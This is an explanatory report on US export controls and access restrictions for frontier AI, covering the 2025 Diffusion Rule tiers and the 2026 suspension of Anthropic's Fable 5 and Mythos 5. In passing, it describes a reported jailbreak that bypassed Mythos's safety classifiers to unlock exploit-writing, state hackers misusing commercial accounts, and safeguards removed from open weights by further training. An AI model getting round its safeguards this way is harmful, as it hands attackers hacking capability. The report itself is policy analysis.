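# Restrictions on Access to Advanced AI, and Whether Oversight Can Make Them Non-Arbitrary

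## What does it mean to restrict access to an AI capability?

Restrictions on access to advanced AI are measures by which a government or a company decides who may use the most capable AI models, and on what terms. These models are usually called frontier models, meaning the strongest general-purpose systems of their time, such as today's Claude from Anthropic, GPT from OpenAI and Gemini from Google. Companies have held models back since at least 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, treats that release as the precedent for today's phased releases. Government controls came later. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces them from October 2022, when the United States tightened its limits on advanced chips bound for China, to June 2026, when it first used the same body of law against a model already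 in service.

A commercial bank in Nairobi might use a frontier model to summarise loan applications. The model runs on its developer's servers. The bank's software sends each application there over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program send requests to another, and receives a summary back. The bank does not own the model and has only an account and a secret key that identifies it.

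This bank is invented, but many real banks are similar. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence in the Banking Sector* found that 66 percent of commercial banks had adopted AI by the end of 2024, and that 68 percent of those banks used generative tools. About half of the institutions using AI listed dependence on third parties among its risks. According to TechArena (2025), Citi has given more than 200 employees in Kenya assistants that run on Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, which are all American.

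### Four points of control

A model needs **chips** for training and again every time someone uses it. The US government can withhold the most advanced ones through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* extends American jurisdiction to US-origin items anywhere in the world, and to some foreign-made items if their makers used specified US technology or software. A Kenyan data-centre operator that wanted to run models in Kenya would notice a chip control immediately, while the Nairobi bank would hardly notice at first, because chips already installed keep running.

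Restrictions on chips are easier to enforce because chips are physical objects with a seller and a buyer, but they can be shipped through third countries. Quartz (2026) described uncertainty about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell processors without the required licences through subsidiaries in places like Malaysia. A firm that cannot buy chips may also rent time on chips that another company owns.

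The **weights** are the numbers a model learns in training. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking permission. The developer decides whether to keep the weights on its own servers (a closed-weight model) or let anyone download them (an open-weight model), and a government can also ban sending them abroad. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bureau deleted the control category in November 2026.

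Withholding a model's weights works only as long as nobody steals or publishes them. Even without the weights, a rival can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers.

The Nairobi bank is most exposed at the third point, **remote access**, which means using a model that stays on the provider's machines. The developer can disable the bank's key so that its next request gets no reply, and a government with authority over the developer can order it to do so. In June 2026, after the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models, the company switched both off for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses using the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time,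 because the legal duty lay on the developer and not on the platforms.

A provider can restore the service as easily as it stopped it, but this kind of denial distinguishes poorly between users. Nationality is hard to verify account by account, and a determined user can gain access through someone respectable. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic detected in September 2025, during an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations, had used ordinary commercial accounts.

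The last kind of restriction is the **developer's choice of customers**, which requires no government involvement. A company can decline to serve a country or an industry, or it can serve the bank a general model while reserving a less guarded version for vetted security researchers. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) defines an "access style" as a way of using a model, such as chatting with it, fine-tuning it (training it further on one's own data), or inspecting and changing its weights. An "access regime" is the whole arrangement of who gets which style. Developers therefore often refuse a customer only some kinds of access, and the bank may not know which kinds it has been denied.

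Kembery and Reed judged the companies' decisions on these matters ad hoc and opaque. OpenAI's safety framework of the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as one. Eighteen months later, RUSI was still asking who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse an excluded customer has. Commercial refusal is easy to impose because the company only has to close or decline an account. It is also the easiest of the four denials to escape if a competitor sells something as good and will accept the customer.

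### How an export control works

Three of the four points can come under export control, the law that requires government permission before an item or technology, such as an AI chip, goes to a foreign place or person. In the United States, the detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations, which are authorized by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

The first step in deciding whether an export needs a licence is to classify the item. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled product a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall mainly under 3A090. An item can be subject to the export regulations without needing a licence, which is required only if another provision requires one for that item, destination, user or use.

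Then the company looks at the destination and the customer. The regulations sort countries into groups. The most important group for AI is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. This includes exports to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

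When a sale needs a licence, the company applies and officials decide under a review policy, which can change even if the list of controlled items stays the same. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, from January 2026, still required a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China, but moved applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions.

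According to BIS's *Penalties*, a criminal violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. As of January 2025, the maximum administrative penalty was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which makes it unlawful for other businesses to take part with it in any export covered by the regulations. Losing these privileges may be the penalty a multinational supplier fears most, and it helps explain why a company would switch a model off for everyone rather than risk serving someone it is barred from serving.

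### Services and published files

These export rules fit API access badly. The regulations define an export mainly as the shipment or transmission of an item out of the country. They also cover the "deemed export", the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A release happens when the person inspects the material or receives it in an exchange. The Nairobi bank receives a paragraph about a loan application, which is neither technology nor source code in any ordinary sense, and the weights stay where they were. Woodward and Rogoyski note that before June 2026, foreign use of American software services over the internet had not generally counted as an export.

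Export controls are also hard to apply to AI services in practice. COCOM, the Western committee that policed technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, restricted machines and blueprints. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the newer practice of restricting access as a shift "from controlling things to controlling relationships". An exporter can check a crate of chips against one named customer before it leaves, but a bank may call a model thousands of times a day on behalf of staff whose passports the developer has never seen. BIS treats a deemed export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, and a seller of API access has had little reason to record either. A buyer who never receives a machine is no worse off than before, but a customer who loses a service also loses whatever it has built on that service. In June, some businesses' automated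 work stopped halfway through a task.

Officials still tend to restrict access by controlling a physical item when they can find one. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, uses controls on chip exports to deal with companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres because they cannot import them. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulations' measure of chip capacity, counted across linked sites. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on shipments. The rule concerns the rental of raw computing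 power. The older definitions are least useful for a different kind of access, such as a bank buying answers from an American developer's model.

The regulations also generally don't cover model weights that anyone may download, because they exclude "published" software and technology, which includes anything posted on a public website with no restriction on sharing it further. Changing this rule would not recover the copies people already have. Anyone who holds a copy can easily duplicate it, and anyone with modest skill can remove its safeguards through further training. Kembery and Reed urge developers to be especially wary of releasing downloadable weights, since they cannot retract them later. The United States had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it restricted the export of strong encryption. The knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the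 government had largely dismantled the controls.

A government can still block the next version of an open model, or forbid its own companies to host the current one. For countries that rely on open models as insurance, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping lawfully obtained weights together with the capacity to run them. Running them is the expensive part. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, and the processors that run it must hold all of that in fast memory, so a bank that replaces an API with downloaded weights will soon need to buy chips.

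### Why so few countries host frontier developers

The bank probably couldn't turn to a Kenyan developer instead, because almost all frontier AI comes from the United States and China. The two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models, according to figures Woodward and Rogoyski cite from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

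Cost, and how fast it is growing, explains most of this. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the hardware and energy cost of a leading model's final training run has risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that continues, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 processors, the usual size in 2026, requires $3 billion to $5 billion of capital and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Research staff account for a quarter to half of development costs, and the few people who know how to do the work are already employed.

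However, matching a given level of performance is getting cheaper. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed roughly every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 might cost single-digit millions in 2026. A determined state can therefore build last year's model, but it will still be behind when it finishes. Most governments have settled for less than a frontier developer of their own. Kenya, for example, is using its geothermal energy to attract a data-centre campus with foreign partners, platforms and hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestically controlled servers for sensitive government work, running open or licensed models, would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. These would give a government a fallback if a foreign supplier withdrew, though not one as capable as what the supplier sells.

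### Two complaints

Some critics object that these restrictions are unilateral and follow no rules. The June 2026 order, for example, came without published criteria and, at first, without exceptions even for allies. Defenders reply that a dangerous capability can be discovered within days of a model's release, too fast for ordinary rule-making. This leaves open whether an urgent restriction can also be non-arbitrary, meaning roughly that it has stated reasons, evidence and a process for review.

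The other complaint is that the burden falls hardest on developing countries, which have no frontier developer of their own. RUSI expects these countries to look elsewhere, notably to Chinese open models, as the gap between AI haves and have-nots widens. However, when the Central Bank of Kenya surveyed lenders and credit bureaus in 2025, over a year before the June order, they most often named a shortage of skills and high costs as obstacles to adopting AI, each cited by 46 percent of respondents.

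## How did the 2025 US rule sort countries into tiers?

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule, is the most elaborate set of published rules on access to advanced AI so far. The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes earlier American chip controls as "a simple line drawn around China and a small handful of countries". The new rule required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement depending on where the buyer and its parent company were based. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to start complying, so nobody knows how it would have worked in practice.

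### Who was in each tier

The rule sorted countries into lists, which commentators call tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners: ten EU members (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Finland) and eight others (Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand). The bottom tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed D:5 countries, such as China, Russia and Iran. Almost everyone else was in the middle tier, including India, Brazil, Kenya, Switzerland, Singapore and most of the other 17 EU members, such as Poland, Portugal and Austria.

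| | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | No licence, once the buyer had signed a certificate | Licences presumed approved up to a national cap, then refused; other routes for small orders and approved data centres | Licences presumed refused |
| Weights of the most advanced closed models | No licence, if the storage site met security conditions | Licences presumed refused for local firms; top-tier firms could store weights at secure sites | Licences presumed refused |

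A company's eligibility depended on its headquarters as much as its location. For example, the German subsidiary of a Polish company could not use Germany's exemption because its parent was in the middle tier. In the certificate, a top-tier buyer promised not to pass the chips to firms from outside the tier or rent those firms enough computing power to train a frontier model.

BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. A country's government had to have measures against diversion, the onward movement of technology to forbidden users. The country also needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States. Later in the same document, BIS described the second criterion in terms of economic benefits instead. It published no assessment of individual countries, so Portugal could not tell which criterion it had failed.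 The rule also had no procedure for applying to join the top tier.

The bureau gave fuller reasons for requiring licences everywhere. Chinese companies had already bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries the older rules did not cover, and stolen model weights can be copied anywhere instantly. Officials therefore wanted to see every large transaction, even with allies. They also accepted that foreign firms would find uses for AI that American firms would miss, and that American developers might need to build data centres abroad.

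The rule also had a diplomatic aim. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the whole AI market. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the rule offered larger chip allowances to governments that aligned their export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

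### What the middle-tier cap allowed

The rule measured chips in total processing performance (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, one takes the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, and multiplies by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. Each middle-tier country had an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027:

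790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

This matches the figure of 50,000 advanced processors that the White House gave. A government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its allocation:

2 × 790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 100,000 chips

A country had to qualify for the doubling, and the regulation allowed an increase of "up to 100%" rather than guaranteeing the full amount. The list of countries that had qualified was still empty in the published text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the cap, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. Because the cap was set in terms of total performance, a country that bought chips twice as fast as the H100 could have only half as many. The cap of fifty thousand H100s, which covered an entire country for three years, is half the size of a single cluster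 of the kind that frontier developers commonly use in 2026.

However, much of the trade fell outside the cap. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, from an Indian defence institute, notes that small orders did not count towards it. Each customer buying directly from the exporter could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The Nairobi bank could easily have equipped its own server room within that limit.

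Larger buyers could apply to become a "validated end user", a data-centre operator that BIS has approved in advance. A middle-tier company with this status had a separate allowance in each country where it won approval. The allowance rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.064 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep such companies about twelve months behind the clusters it expected frontier training to need.

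An approved operator had to screen its staff, remove certain Chinese equipment from its supply chain, keep its server area free of windows, and report to the bureau twice a year, including a list of its customers. The text was inconsistent about whether the host government also needed an agreement with Washington. One clause made it a condition, while another only allowed US officials to seek assurances first.

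Companies from the top tier needed only one approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside the bottom tier, provided they kept at least 75 percent of their computing power in top-tier countries and put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, none of these chips counted against the host country's cap. An American company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Kenya, more than Kenya's entire cap. The cap applied mainly to locally owned data centres that had not gained approval, so a middle-tier country could host a lot of computing power as long as a foreign company owned it.

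### The control on model weights

The rule also created the first American export control on model weights, under classification number 4E091. The control covered closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS used training computation as a stand-in for capability because the two tend to rise together and developers set a computing budget before training begins. The bureau conceded that better measures might appear. It did not control models trained with less computation because foreign sources already offered equivalents.

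Open-weight models were exempt at any size. When the rule came out, the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained above the threshold. It judged that the benefits of open models to small companies and independent safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being. A company could also fine-tune an open model and keep the result private without triggering the control, if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher.

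Under a second exemption, the threshold rose as open-weight models improved. A closed model was exempt if the best open-weight model was at least as capable, since there would be little reason to steal a model no better than one anyone could download. The comparison included open-weight models from any country, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American control by releasing a stronger one.

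These controls did not restrict remote access. BIS expected people everywhere to keep using frontier models through apps and APIs, and gave this as a reason why controlling weights would do little economic harm. Under the Diffusion Rule, the Nairobi bank could have kept using its account. An American developer could also have stored its weights in a secure Kenyan data centre to serve the bank faster, but transferring them to a Kenyan company would have required a licence that BIS would probably have refused.

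### How the rule reached goods made abroad

Many AI chips never pass through the United States. The US government controls them through the **foreign direct product rule**, which brings a foreign-made item under American export law if its maker used specified American technology, software or equipment. The rule tests both the product and its destination. The product test covers, for example, whether the item is an advanced chip and whether it came from a factory with major equipment derived from American technology.

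Before 2025, a chip met the destination test only if it was going to certain countries of concern. The Diffusion Rule changed the test to "worldwide". A chip made in Taiwan with American tools and shipped to Warsaw would then have needed American permission, or one of the rule's exceptions, on the same terms as a chip shipped from California.

The rule extended the same logic to models. It treated the place where a model was trained as a factory and the chips inside as its major equipment. If a French developer had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in Paris, the weights would have been subject to American law, and the developer would have needed a US licence to give them to an Indian company. Further training on uncontrolled chips would not have removed the control. If the developer had published the weights, the control would not have applied.

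### Comments and objections

The bureau issued the Diffusion Rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. It could do this because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from the usual requirement to consult the public first. Comments were due by 15 May 2025, the day compliance was to begin for most of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's docket (2025) records 67 comments.

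On the day the rule was published, the European Commission expressed concern about the limits on some member states and argued that it was in America's interest for the whole EU to buy its chips freely. The headquarters test would have been awkward for the EU's single market, since a Portuguese company would have stayed in its tier even if it opened a data centre in France. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) found it surprising that the United States would cap sales to countries it did not consider adversaries. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called the rule misguided.

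The incoming administration agreed with much of this. When BIS announced the rescission on 13 May 2025, it said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, promised a strategy of sharing American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. The Diffusion Rule had the same stated aim, so the dispute was over the means, particularly fixed national caps.

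### A repeal that took eighteen months

The May 2025 announcement was a press release and left the regulation in place. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was legally a rule. In February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), BIS sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", a renamed version of the same rulemaking. In August 2026 the eCFR, the official online code, still contained *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, the exemption for the top tier. BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule only that November, through its rule on remote access to chips.

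The long interval created doubt about whether chips going to Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia needed a licence, which Quartz traced to the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. The regulation's wording suggests why. An older clause had required licences for chips going to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere in the world. The Diffusion Rule narrowed that clause to less powerful chips, presumably because its new worldwide licence requirement covered the strongest ones. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, sellers could wonder whether any rule still covered the strongest chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS answered that the requirement for Chinese-headquartered firms dated from 2023 and had stayed in force throughout, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

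### Deals, packages and sales to China

Instead of setting national caps, the Trump administration began to negotiate with countries individually. In May 2025 it made deals to export chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which the Diffusion Rule had both put in the middle tier. The Biden administration had also dealt with the Gulf individually when it supported a 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, as CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes.

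In July 2025 the president signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, to encourage the worldwide adoption of American AI technology and standards. Under the resulting exports programme, groups of companies propose complete packages of AI technology. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* gives the example of OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia building a data centre in a country and selling access to models there. The companies must report who will build, own and operate the data centre. IAPS interprets the order as an attempt to extend the approach of the Gulf deals to other countries.

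At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, US officials announced new financing for AI exports, including a World Bank fund, according to MeriTalk. The Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, is also to support these exports. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reported that the administration had not disclosed how much it would initially spend or which companies had applied. A government seeking a package therefore has no figure to plan around comparable to the allowance that a middle-tier government could look up under the Diffusion Rule.

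US policy towards China has since loosened compared with the old bottom tier. Case-by-case review of H200 sales took effect in January 2026, exactly a year after the Diffusion Rule appeared in the Federal Register. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists three conditions for exporters, who must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, have the chips tested by a third party there, and have safeguards covering their customers and remote users. The 2026 rule applies only to shipments from the United States.

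### Is there a successor?

No single system has replaced the three tiers as of December 2026. The national caps and the control on model weights are gone, but the United States still sorts countries when it licenses chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored the earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1 and D:4, alongside the standing requirement for D:5 companies. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries of national security and missile technology concern and include several Gulf states. Most other countries, including Kenya and Poland, are outside these groups, so ordinary buyers there generally need no licence.

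The November rule then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by name. BIS said they present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. As under the Diffusion Rule, American ownership makes access easier. A Brazilian company that wants advanced chips for a data centre in São Paulo needs a licence, but an American competitor in the same city does not, provided its supplier reports the sale.

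## What has the US government restricted since June 2026?

Since June 2026, the US government has restricted access to the newest American AI models and, separately, the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies. In June, it made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, using the only binding order it is known to have issued against models already in service. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of its next model at officials' request. In August, the White House completed a framework for reviewing future models, but it has declined to publish it. The chip rule followed in November and is more conventional, with a public text and a numerical threshold.

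### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to a handful of partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank critical of the administration, traces the June executive order to that announcement.

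President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It provides for a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides how well a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". Under this wording, a model with dangerous capabilities in biology but mediocre hacking ability would not be covered.

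The rest of the process is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the trusted partners are due to receive the model, so the public could wait longer. News reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before release. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, notes that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

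The order is also meant to get strong models to people who defend computer systems. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help public agencies and critical infrastructure operators obtain covered models where appropriate, and gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. It makes no similar provision for foreign hospitals or banks.

The section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. According to Axios' *Scoop* on the Anthropic letter, the White House's chief AI adviser, David Sacks, secured this language because he feared "regulatory capture", in which the biggest companies turn regulation to their own advantage. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which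 the department used ten days later.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for general use, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

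American officials examined Fable 5 before the review framework existed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards before launch.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed letter" from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. BIS uses such letters to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a rule for everyone. This letter required Anthropic to get a licence before either model could go anywhere outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing for government records, states in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) that the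 company had ninety minutes to comply. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and foreign military intelligence, and an Anthropic customer soon sued to overturn the directive.

Americans at home could in principle have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have stopped most users abroad, but not foreigners in the US, such as a Canadian engineer in Seattle. An American company with a product built on Fable 5 might also have had foreign staff or customers whom Anthropic could not identify. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately, continuing to serve Americans would have meant risking a violation each time Anthropic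 answered someone it could not identify, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic described the product it was withdrawing as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The letter arrived at 12:21 on Saturday morning, Nairobi time. If the bank's loan summaries had run on Fable 5, they would have stopped over the weekend. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so once its staff worked out what had happened, the bank could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

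### What triggered the letter?

Both sides agree that another company had reported a way to bypass the safeguards, but they disagree about how serious it was and whether it justified the government's response.

The government's account comes mainly from an unnamed administration official who spoke to Axios. The official said the administration was alarmed when another company claimed it could bypass the safeguards on Mythos. Officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, failed, and sent the letter. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

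According to public reports summarised by Mayer Brown, the bypass unlocked the model's unrestricted ability to find previously unknown flaws and write working code to exploit them. The warning came from a credible company, which Anthropic later named as Amazon, a Glasswing partner that sells access to Claude through its own cloud service.

Anthropic replied on the night of the letter that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no details of the security concern. The company called the bypass narrow, meaning it unlocked one specific behaviour and left the other safeguards working. It said the flaws the model had found were few, minor and already known.

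In the following weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (an earlier model from China's Moonshot AI) could all identify the same flaws. Amazon's report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

This comparison is the most specific evidence either side has offered, though it comes from the company with the most to lose. It suggests that the results in Amazon's report would have given an attacker nothing new, but it does not show how much else the bypass, or a better version of it, might have unlocked. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards, so officials had reason to worry about any gap in those safeguards.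 Anthropic also expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

The dispute is therefore largely about whether a small gap justifies withdrawing a product. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because no company can make a model that nobody can trick. There was also no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass is, though Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

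Both accounts are incomplete. Anthropic's two statements don't mention a request to pause the release, which is central to the official's version. The official's argument about hardening government systems would have applied equally before 9 June, when American testers were already working on Fable 5.

Some critics suspect the administration holds a grudge against Anthropic. The Defense Department has been in a legal fight with the company since February over the department's attempt to designate it a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress cites this "bad blood" as a reason not to give the administration the benefit of the doubt, but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

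### How access returned

On 26 June, two weeks after his first letter, Lutnick sent a second that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not mention an exemption for Fable 5. A few American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure therefore regained access to Mythos 5, while Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline.

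The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

| Date (2026) | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with talks under way on other partners |

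Fable 5 had been unavailable for 19 days. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services had to wait longer, because Anthropic restored its own products first and promised only to re-enable the others "as quickly as possible". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

Anthropic's own announcement is the main source for what it did in return. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

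According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the center did consider the old safeguards that strong, it is harder to see why they warranted a worldwide shutdown.

The company also made four commitments to the government:

- Officials will get earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. Anthropic will assign technical staff to help test them.
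- Anthropic will promptly tell the government about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and reserve computing power for government testing.
- It will work with officials and competitors towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic presents these as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals, so it is unclear which, if any, the government demanded. The company was also still coordinating with officials over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, though it no longer needed a licence to give it to them.

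### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, but instead released them only to a small group of trusted partners. The company said it had shown the models to the government beforehand and was limiting the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news". RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" but considered it the best route to wider access.

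It is unclear who chose the customers. RANE says the federal government vetted them, whereas OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. A company that only informs officials who its customers are keeps more control than one that waits for officials to approve each customer.

On 8 July, the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress. The restriction had lasted 12 days. It was much milder than the one on Anthropic, because OpenAI held back a new product and did not have to withdraw anything customers were already using. The Nairobi bank would have waited a little longer for GPT-5.6.

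Officials have described their role inconsistently. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic, he wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). In mid-July, a White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve companies' AI releases. In the same CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said the administration was now deciding which companies and other bodies could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves.

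The Center for American Progress calls the result a "de facto licensing system". It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together they do, because any developer that receives a request now knows what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, but hard to prove from one case. OpenAI had its own reason to cooperate, since it was negotiating with the government over the rules for later releases. The argument would be stronger if a developer had openly refused a request and been punished for it. The unnamed official's account of Anthropic comes close to describing such a case, but Anthropic has not confirmed that part.

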